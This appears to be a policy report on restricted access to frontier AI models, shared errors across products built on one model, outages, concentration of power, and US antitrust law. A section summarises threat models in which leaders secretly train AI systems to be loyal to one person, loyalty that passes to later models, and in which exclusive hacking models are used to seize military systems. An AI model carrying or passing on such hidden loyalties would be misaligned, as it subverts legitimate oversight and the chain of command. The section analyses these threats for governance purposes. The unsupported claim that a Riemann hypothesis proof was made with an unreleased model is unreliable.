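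The head start was probably shorter than Epoch's central estimate of seven months. In June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while using about a third as many output tokens. Anyone could buy Sol 13 days later. Attackers didn't necessarily gain Mythos Preview's abilities that day, because OpenAI sold Sol with safeguards. OpenAI also said Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. A developer that sold a similar model without safeguards would have ended the head start completely. Anthropic has since warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos at hacking.

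Much of the security benefit reaches people who never had access to Mythos Preview. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's projects repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including firms that Anthropic turned away. The commercial benefit is less widely shared. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had the model while many smaller competitors didn't.

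Even a model that finds no additional flaws can give one firm an advantage. Suppose two security firms each find 50 real flaws for a bank. One uses the restricted model and raises 10 false alarms, and the other raises 50. If checking each report takes two hours, the first firm needs 120 hours and the second 200. The first can charge less or take on more clients, and it may keep those clients after its competitor gets the same model.

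Besanson treats this as a different problem from slow service, because competition among the ordinary models doesn't remove it. The sign of it is that customers fall into two distinct groups by how capable a model they can use. Besanson proposes "tier transparency" as the remedy.

Besanson's two measures, the gap in ability between tiers and the share of paying customers excluded, help show who loses. The gap varies greatly by subject. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs in June. Opus 4.8, the model that answered when Fable 5's filters blocked a request, succeeded in 16.6%. On a test of scientific computing in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, with the difference coming from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A security company had a lot to lose from exclusion in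 June, while a company that makes contract-review software would have lost almost nothing.

A regulator would learn more by measuring the share of customers excluded in each market separately, because the share across all markets can mislead. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, so even if all 200 or so Glasswing organisations were among them, over 98% of these customers would have been excluded. But most of these customers don't sell security products. If Anthropic admitted only one of ten competing firms, the other nine could be in serious trouble, whereas if it admitted all ten, none would gain an advantage over the others, however many customers it left out in other markets.

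Neither measure includes the lab, which always has access to its own model. Anthropic's code-scanning service, for example, now runs on Mythos 5.2.

### A lab's choice and a state's choice

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. In general, a private company owes a rejected applicant no explanation, though it has to worry about its reputation and about losing the applicant's other business. A government is supposed to answer to courts and legislators, but in June the US government gave Anthropic no written details of its concern. The executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a firm that the government and a lab leave off their list of trusted partners would have to base any challenge on some other law.

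Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That would be better than what happened in both April and June. A small security firm would know from a published standard what it had to do to qualify, and written reasons would give it something to dispute.

The government closed access much faster than it reopened it. Anthropic shut down both models on the day the letter arrived, but partial access to Mythos 5 took 14 days to return, and Fable 5 took 19. A fast shutdown is valuable if officials are right about a danger, but if they are wrong, everyone has to wait while they check. Anthropic had some 50 partners and took about eight weeks to invite 150 more, which was slow for the organisations waiting but gave it time to learn from the first group.

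Delay matters more when a lead is short. The order gives the government 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model. That would have taken up about a third of the 93 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Sol, and the 90 days in the May draft would have taken up almost all of them. Government agencies could have protected their own systems in that time, but a bank or a hospital software company would have gained very little.

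Both labs and governments can show favouritism when they choose customers. Amazon and Google, which are investors in Anthropic, were launch partners. They also run systems that millions of organisations depend on, so an impartial judge would probably have admitted them too. Favouritism is harder to rule out among less widely relied-on firms, where Anthropic might choose between two similar security firms, one of which is a large customer.

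A government may favour companies that cooperate with it politically, or companies from its own country. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That test is much vaguer than whether a model helps people break into computers, so it leaves more room for favouritism. The NSA's role is another concern, because the agency spies on foreign computer systems as well as helping to protect American ones. It may want a powerful hacking model for its own use while deciding how others get it.

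Competitors could also try to use the government's power against a lab. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to get a model taken off the market, a competitor has a reason to find one and report it to officials instead of to the lab. Nothing suggests that Amazon had this motive, and it lost cloud sales when Fable became unavailable. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale could make this tactic harder by giving a low score to a jailbreak that only reveals what weaker models can already do.

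Joint selection under the executive order might correct some of these biases, since officials could question a lab's preference for its investors and the lab could question officials' preference for their allies. It might also combine both biases, if each side accepted the other's favourites. The order tells agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A lab looking for partners with large systems and skilled staff might overlook these organisations.

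Foreign customers have the most to fear when a government chooses who gets access. Anthropic's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, but ten days later the government barred every foreign national from the new models. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners when the controls ended. Labs exclude foreigners too, as Anthropic does with majority-Chinese-owned companies, but unlike a government, they lose revenue with every customer they turn away. Foreign customers also can't vote in American elections. A bank in Frankfurt therefore has good reason to keep a second supplier outside the United States, or an open-weight model on its own servers, even if the substitute is months behind.

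## Shared errors and outages when many products use one model

When the US government's order took Fable off the market in June 2026, every product built on it lost the model the same evening. Products that share a model can also make the same errors, which are much harder to notice than an outage. If the model misreads a certain kind of payslip, every lender that relies on it may turn down the same applicants, although each lender seems to have made its own decision.

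### Five lenders and one mistake

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data and cut-off, they reject the same people, and the chance rises to one in ten.

If 100,000 good applicants each apply to all five lenders, there are 50,000 wrongful rejections whether the lenders' errors are independent or shared. With independent errors, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them can borrow from another lender. If the errors are shared, all five lenders reject the same 10,000 people, who then can't borrow from any of them.

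Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object to this kind of example in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. When the number of jobs or loans is fixed, sharing a tool changes who misses out but not how many people do. In the example, almost 10,000 more people get loans when lenders decide independently, which is possible only if the lenders have the money for those extra loans. If they can fund only 90,000 loans, 10,000 good applicants go without either way.

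Hedden and Raghavan think lending works roughly like this, though a lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money. Their objection is weaker when nothing limits the number of approvals. For example, a bank's fraud check can clear every honest customer. If all banks use the same model, a customer the model wrongly flags may be unable to open an account anywhere.

### How a better tool can leave every firm worse off

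Sharing a tool can also hurt the firms that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that hire one after the other, in random order, each choosing one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate ranking from an outside vendor, which gives both firms the same list.

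The firm that hires second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both firms use the vendor's list and it wrongly ranks a good candidate at the bottom, both miss the chance to hire that person. If the second firm has its own ranking, it may spot someone the first firm undervalued.

The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires when three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. It uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. A firm's own staff, with a factor of 2, put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor, with a factor of 2.15, does so 59.5% of the time.

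| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own staff | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Uses the vendor | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm does better using the vendor's list, whatever the other does, so both use it and get 61.7 each, compared with 62.1 if both had relied on their own staff. With the shared list, both firms miss the best candidate 12.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% when they rank separately.

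Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, there is always a more accurate shared tool that produces this result, no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are. The first is that, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second, which makes an independent second look worth having. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always satisfies both conditions, but some other ranking models don't, and in one well-known model sharing makes no difference.

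The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The benefit of a tool that is much better than the alternatives also outweighs the harm. In the table's example, the loss disappears once the vendor's factor exceeds about 2.22. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that sharing doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theory is therefore a weak reason to avoid a clearly superior model, but it explains why downstream firms may all choose a slightly better one even when they would gain from using different models.

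### Whether the same people really fail everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures repeated failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A score of 1 means no more repeated failure than chance would produce. The five lenders with a shared model would score 10,000.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained small models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The data included 1,000 German credit contracts and census records for 3.6 million Americans. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate records drawn from the same source. Accuracy was almost identical, but the models that shared records generally made errors about the same people more often. The effect was stronger for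 individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

Bommasani and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether sharing a foundation model makes systems fail the same people. In a test on photographs of celebrities, they built some systems on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and trained others from scratch. The systems trained from scratch failed the same people most often. The systems built on CLIP did so more often when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. The researchers found the same difference with a language model. Most firms today adapt a model by writing instructions, which also leaves its weights unchanged, but these experiments didn't test that method.

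*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used one screening vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics's models used the results to recommend or reject them. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Repeated rejection was still more common than chance would predict after the researchers accounted for differences in rejection rates between positions.

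For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. There, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if each company had decided independently. The two datasets covered different kinds of jobs, so the vendor may not explain the whole difference.

Only 42 pymetrics models served more than one employer. Some applicants failed with every employer even when different models assessed them, so separate models from one supplier can still reject the same people. This happened partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' suitability, so some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable. The models were also simple classifiers, not language models.

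Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, switching to another company's model may therefore do less to help a customer avoid shared errors.

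They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, in which case the models' agreement would be correct. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, the newest models led to the best hires overall, even though their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

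More recent tests also suggest that the maker's name is a poor guide to whether models make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok models had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. In a small study of fact-checking, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a model from Google's Gemma family than those of a smaller Qwen model.

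The next table applies the correlations from the judging test to two of the lenders, each of which rejects 10% of good applicants. Credit decisions may produce different correlations.

| The two lenders' models | Correlation of errors | Good applicants whom both reject |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| One frontier, one open-weight | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Frontier models from different labs | 0.42 | 4.8% |
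| The same model, used identically | 1 | 10.0% |

### Outages and backup models

A model's errors come from its weights, so they appear wherever it runs. Outages usually come from the machines and software that run the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

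On 4 February 2026, a 35-minute outage hit Anthropic's Claude app, Claude Code and the API together (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude models*, 2026). A longer disruption on 2 March left thousands of users without access. Some API functions also failed, and a fix came more than three and a half hours after the first notice (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)*, 2026). On 28 April, the app was unavailable and the API returned more errors than usual for 78 minutes (Anthropic, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, 2026).

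Anthropic's incident reports don't name any outside product that stopped working, so the effect on downstream firms is uncertain. Any product that sent its requests straight to Anthropic and had no backup was exposed to each incident, although some of its requests may have got through.

A firm can protect itself from some outages by buying the same model from a second host. A cloud company's Claude service, for example, may keep running when Anthropic's own API fails. But both services should give much the same answers, including the mistakes. A second host wouldn't have helped during the Fable shutdown in June, but a model from another lab would have.

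If a supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a firm that depends on it alone loses about 44 hours of service a year. With a second supplier that is equally reliable and fails independently, the firm loses about 13 minutes. Outages may overlap more often than this, because labs rent computing from some of the same companies. If one lab fails, its customers may also all switch to another at once, and that lab may not have enough spare computing to serve them.

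Another lab's model can take over simple work, such as summarising documents or sorting emails, if the firm has already tested it. It will have trouble finishing a job that an agent has already started, because labs encrypt the reasoning their models produce along the way. It also lacks any fine-tuning the firm has paid for, and a security company's approval to use one lab's restricted model doesn't carry over to another's. A lender that switches models may also reject an applicant it would have accepted before the switch.

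The software that switches between models, called a gateway, can fail too. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a study by employees of the vendor Metriqual, found that the most serious gateway failures gave no sign of trouble. In the study's tests, one fault lost part of a conversation's history and another corrupted the instructions an agent was sending to its tools. Standard health checks would have reported that everything was working.

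### Whether keeping models in-house would help

If labs stopped supplying other firms, each model's mistakes would stay within its maker's products, but most people would still depend on one model if one lab's product then won most of the market.

Suppose ten equally popular products all run on one lab's model. If the lab stops supplying the others and its own product takes 70% of the market, with the rest split evenly between two other labs' models, the market becomes as diverse as one with 1.9 equally popular models, up from one. (This figure is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration.) If the lab's product took 95%, the figure would be only 1.1. If all the labs kept supplying other firms and the ten products were spread evenly across four models, it would be four.

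By the same measure, Menlo's estimates of the labs' shares of API spending in 2025 are equivalent to a market with about three and a half suppliers of equal size. Customers are less protected than they would be with that many independent suppliers, because models from different labs make many of the same errors.

Supplying other firms can also protect people from some outages. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) lists only the company's own app as affected by a 45-minute disruption on 18 June, so products built on the API could probably keep running. A downstream firm can also move its users to another lab's model, whereas people who use a lab's own app have to find another product themselves.

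How much firms' errors overlap also depends on how they use the model. One lender might use it only to read the income on a payslip and then apply its own rules, while another lets it decide who gets the loan. Both will share some misreadings, but only the second will adopt the model's judgement of who is a good risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found a similar difference in programming contests, where AI assistants seemed to make competitors' code more alike but left their approaches to the problem varied. It predicts that approaches will converge more when people hand the problem-solving itself to the AI.

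A single shared system has advantages too. Hedden and Raghavan point out that bias is easier to find and correct in one tool than in many interacting ones. In their simulations of hiring, a shared tool that averaged many independent estimates of each candidate did better than separate tools, which did better than an ordinary shared tool. Combining today's language models may not supply such independent estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

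A lender choosing a second model therefore needs to know how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Public benchmarks already test many models on the same questions, and Kim and colleagues want benchmark operators to track shared errors routinely.

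## Who gains power and who gets the benefits

A second supplier can protect a lender from one lab's mistakes, but it offers much less protection if one lab becomes far more capable than the others and keeps its best model to itself. That lab could use the model to speed up its own research, enter one market after another, or gain political influence. People who fear this want labs to share access widely. Others think wide access makes AI more dangerous and harder to slow down.

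### What labs already keep inside

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. That was six weeks before the company announced Project Glasswing and 15 weeks before it put Fable 5 on general sale.

The gap seems to have grown since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some people at the labs want to stop releasing new frontier models and sell only products for fields such as science, mathematics and office work. The sources are anonymous, but some evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude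 to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A lab's staff can also do more than its customers with the same model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that labs often use internal versions that comply with any request. Labs may also let a model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore argues against limiting "internal deployment" to models that only the developer can use. It favors including any model that does privileged work inside a lab, even one that customers can buy. On that view, selling a model reduces the lab's advantage but doesn't end it.

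Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies developing them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release.

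The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some were recruited through personal recommendations. Twelve mentioned the risk of helping competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. On the other side, ten said labs need revenue and investors, and seven thought a government might stop a lab from hoarding such a model.

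### From a research lead to political power

If a lab's private model doubles the speed of its research, while competitors' weaker models increase theirs by only 50%, the lab does 24 months of work in a year and the competitors do 18. The lab's lead grows by six months every year, and faster if each new model speeds up research more than the last.

A long lead would also change the commercial case for selling access. In the earlier example of ten markets, a lab earned the most by building products where it could and selling its model everywhere else, because it lacked the staff and knowledge to enter every market. If AI could supply the missing skills, the lab could enter all ten. Ten products at $150 million each would earn it $1,500 million a year, against $600 million from selling to all ten firms, so it would have no commercial reason to supply anyone.

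Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the concern about power from the market to the state. It covers AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, a level well beyond the models of the time.

Power first concentrates in fewer labs, because training costs rise, the leading lab's AI speeds up that lab's research, or a government merges competing projects. It then concentrates in fewer people inside the leading lab. Once AI systems do the research, the lab no longer needs most of the employees who might have refused a dangerous order or told outsiders about it. A chief executive or senior official can demand a version of the model without safeguards and use it to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation can pass that loyalty on, until armies and governments rely on systems that will obey someone outside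 the chain of command.

A coup normally needs willing soldiers, but this route does not. Forethought describes other routes too. Someone with exclusive access to a far better hacking model might seize control of military robots that other companies had built. A head of state might use superior political advice to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and weaken the courts.

The chain could break at many points, since generals may refuse to rely on autonomous weapons and auditors may find the hidden loyalty. But selling access to ordinary businesses does little to break it. A law firm that can use a lab's model to review contracts can't inspect a military drone, though a competing lab or an auditor with equally good AI might be able to. Forethought's advice therefore depends on which ability is involved.

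| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | No wide sharing, but several government bodies should oversee it |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | The lab's employees, auditors and outside evaluators |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, and otherwise a broad group that includes all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

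Forethought strongly advises against letting any single actor have sole access to a dangerous ability. A lab could follow this advice without offering its best model to every firm that asks, and Project Glasswing already resembles what Forethought recommends for hacking. But a general-purpose model has all these abilities together. To share its skill at strategy but not at hacking, a lab needs filters that can distinguish the two, and Fable's filters still block many harmless requests.

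### The case against wide supply

Sharing a model protects people from misuse by the lab's leaders but can make it easier for others to misuse it. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that competitors and eventually open models will match Mythos's hacking abilities, and that a smaller group could then cause serious political disruption. Such a group might only need to disable key computer systems at a critical moment, such as during a disputed election, rather than overpower the state.

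Supplying other firms also funds the race between labs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will fund larger training runs in steps, checking what each round of products earns before paying for the next run. A start-up founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that labs had to raise another $20 billion every year and show growing revenue to get it. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from metered use, so ending API sales would greatly reduce its research budget. But a lab that replaced those sales with successful products of its own could race just as fast. Only a lab that sold nothing would clearly have less to spend, unless investors were willing to wait for revenue.

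The most serious objection to selling a model is that, if it helps competitors catch up, the leader may no longer be able to pause for safety and stay ahead. A lab with a two-year lead can stop for six months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead, but a lab with a two-month lead can't. This matters only if the leader would use its lead that way. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, but wants labs to slow down.

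*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a release probably reduces misuse for the first weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because each release teaches people about the risks and gives defenders better tools. A long delay followed by a sudden release would also leave society with more to adjust to at once. The essay therefore advises labs not to delay public release unless they also slow development and their own use of the model.

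That advice led the essay to conclude that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training, mainly because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. But an attack can do serious harm without causing a global catastrophe, for example when a hospital loses its records, and Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. The case for withholding it briefly while defenders fixed those flaws is therefore stronger than the essay suggests, and much stronger than the case for withholding it while Anthropic used it to build a more powerful model.

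### One project or several

If labs can't slow down because they are racing one another, governments could put all frontier development in one project. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) sets out the arguments on both sides. A single project would give spies fewer targets and might end the race among Western labs. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A bigger American lead would leave more time to slow down later, but China might respond to a merger by speeding up, and bureaucracy could slow the American project.

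People who want public control disagree about who should exercise it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies over a single country if the first project to reach AGI might become a world government. The arrangement would be temporary, with fixed voting power, and countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

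R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings similar demands for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

The risk of a coup is a better reply. Nationalisation would move control from executives to officials, and *AI-Enabled Coups* lists heads of state and military leaders among the people most likely to seize power. With only one project, no outside lab would have AI good enough to check that project's systems for hidden loyalties. The army and the government would depend on a single supplier, with no competitor pushing it to share its best models. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that centralising would be bad, largely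 because it would concentrate power in this way, but they think the overall answer is very unclear.

Some compromises keep part of the benefit. Forethought suggests letting several organisations sell access to the models that a central project trains. The project could then halt training without cutting off anyone's existing service, and firms would still compete to build products. Another proposal, from a series of Forethought articles, is for an international project to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, chiefly AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author isn't sure this is technically possible.

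A single project makes a pause easier to order, but whoever can order the pause can also end it, and can use the model however they like in the meantime. The project's safety therefore depends on the people who can overrule its leader.

### Whether rented access shares power

Renting out access to a model spreads wealth more reliably than power. Customers can lose access, as Fable's did in June, but they keep some of what they gained. A bank that used the model to repair its software still has the repairs, and a drug company keeps its patent. However, a business whose daily work depends on the model's agents may have to stop.

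The difference matters most when the customer is supposed to keep the supplier in check. If a parliament's investigators use a lab's model to examine that lab's political activity, the lab can cut off their access when they find something. Forethought recommends contracts that give both governments and labs bargaining power, since neither side can rewrite a contract alone. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is a much better safeguard than relying on one supplier, provided that a single government order can't shut them all off.

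Those who can pay for more computing also gain more power from a model, even if everyone has access to it. If a lab runs 100,000 copies of its model to plan a lobbying campaign, a newspaper with money for 20 copies can't investigate the campaign on equal terms. Forethought recognises this problem and wants its rules against misuse to apply even where many people can use a model but few can afford to run it at full strength.

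### Whether followers can catch up with the leader's own model

Parker Whitfill has asked why automated research should give a lab a lasting lead. In Whitfill's example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and gets ahead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

OpenAI would also have GPT-8, though, and probably sooner. The competitor saves money, but it can get ahead only if it has more computing power or better ideas, or if OpenAI waits. The value of OpenAI's early start depends on how fast research moves. If a new generation takes six months, three months of private use puts OpenAI half a generation ahead. If AI cuts that time to one month, OpenAI will have finished GPT-11 by the time it sells GPT-8.

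A leader can also sell a weaker model than the one it uses itself. One researcher told Field and colleagues that labs would train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. Or the leader can sell its best model with a filter that blocks its use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that helping competitors' research is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but that filters might reduce it. Filters can't eliminate this help, because much of the work in an AI lab is ordinary programming that a useful model has to help with.

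Whitfill's objection is therefore strong against a lab that promptly sells everything it has but weak against one that holds back its best model. In practice, labs' leads have been short even without such sales. OpenAI wasn't one of Glasswing's launch partners, but within three months it had a model that rivaled Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### What a 14-day wait changes

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that, under a rule adopted on 30 November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

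In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much various measures would delay two milestones. The figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that labs keep applying each waiting period as AI improves.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
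|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland welcomes the postponement but wants a longer one, and argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

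Delaying a lab's internal research use of a new model narrows its lead over the public only if public release isn't delayed too. If the two-week rule had applied to Mythos, it would have cut Anthropic's head start in research from 15 weeks to 13. If Anthropic sold a new model on the day it finished training, outsiders would have it for two weeks before Anthropic's own capabilities researchers could use it. Competitors could then do the research that Anthropic was postponing, unless Anthropic's filters stopped them. While Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, the gap has no end date, so shortening it by two weeks makes little difference.

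*Beware delaying public deployment* proposes a stricter rule for models that can automate most AI research, requiring a lab to release them to the public before using them for its own research. This would remove the lab's head start, but a dangerous model would also reach the public with less private testing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests temporarily pausing improvements to all frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce the pause by making labs use all their computing to run finished models (inference). Research would stop, and customers might get computing more easily.

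### How the benefits spread

Access to a model rarely does much good by itself. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the largest gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor. The economic historian Paul David used this example in 1990 to explain why computers had so far done little to raise productivity. Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, and each industry has to work out for itself how to use them.

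A hospital can get an API key in minutes, but it then has to connect the model to its records, test it on its own patients' cases, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A bank or a farm has different work to do. Outside firms can do much of this in thousands of places at once, whereas a lab that keeps its model to its own products has to choose where to begin.

A lab that keeps general intelligence to its own products will probably begin with the largest markets. If a product costs the lab $50 million a year to build and run, it isn't worth making software for vets in a small country that would bring in $3 million. A local company that could build the same software on the lab's API for $500,000 would make a good profit. If the lab doesn't supply other firms, those vets must wait for a product that may never come, or make do with a general chatbot.

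Ordinary people can use a lab's own products without waiting for an employer or a software company, which is their one great advantage. ChatGPT has spread very fast for a new technology, though writing emails with a chatbot is a smaller change than redesigning a hospital around AI.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI, and small ones slowest. Eurostat found that about a fifth of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, including over half of large companies and about one in six small ones. The share was about 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Price alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two countries, because firms in both can buy the same models. Differences in skills, software and the mix of industries probably matter more. These figures include older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, as well as chatbots, and they don't measure how much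 anyone gained.

Price matters more where wages are low. The fifty-call agent job described earlier cost $6. If the person who would otherwise do the work earns $30 an hour, the agent pays for itself by saving 12 minutes. If they earn $3 an hour, it has to save two hours. A model at a fifth of the price would have to save only 24 minutes, so cheap models may do more for a poor country than a better model that costs five times as much. Competition among suppliers, including the makers of open-weight models, helps lower prices.

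Some people can't buy the best models because a lab or a government has shut out their country. Supplying models widely through APIs doesn't solve this, since labs and governments can block a country from an API as easily as from an app. Open weights are harder to withhold, but the user needs suitable chips and someone who can maintain the system. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection may find a small model on its own computer more useful than a far better one in a data centre.

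## What law requires and what new rules would change

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier lab to sell its model to other firms. A firm that a lab turns away can sue or complain to a competition authority, but it must show that the lab dominates a market and that its case fits one of the few exceptions to the rule that companies may choose their customers. Those exceptions help a firm that has lost access much more than one that never had it.

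### Refusing a rival in the United States

In the leading American case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T sued Verizon, alleging that it handled competitors' orders badly so that their customers would leave. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to let those competitors use its local telephone network in New York. The Supreme Court ruled that Verizon's alleged conduct wouldn't break antitrust law even if the allegation was true, because a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, leave judges to set prices, and make competitors negotiate with each other, which could lead to collusion.

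The Court kept a narrow exception from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. The company ended the arrangement and refused to sell its own lift tickets to Highlands, even at full retail price. Turning down profitable sales suggested that it was accepting a loss to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko* the Court described the case as at or near the outer limit of what antitrust law forbids.

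In 2021 a federal judge applied these rules to Facebook, which had cut competing apps off from its API. The judge held that Facebook could lawfully refuse API access to competitors as a general policy. Withdrawing access from particular apps might have been illegal, but Facebook had done that in 2013, too long before the government sued.

A plaintiff also has to prove that the lab has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and Menlo put Anthropic's share of API spending at 40% in 2025. A court might accept a narrower market, such as models good enough to run coding agents, but the plaintiff would have to explain why OpenAI's and Google's models weren't adequate substitutes.

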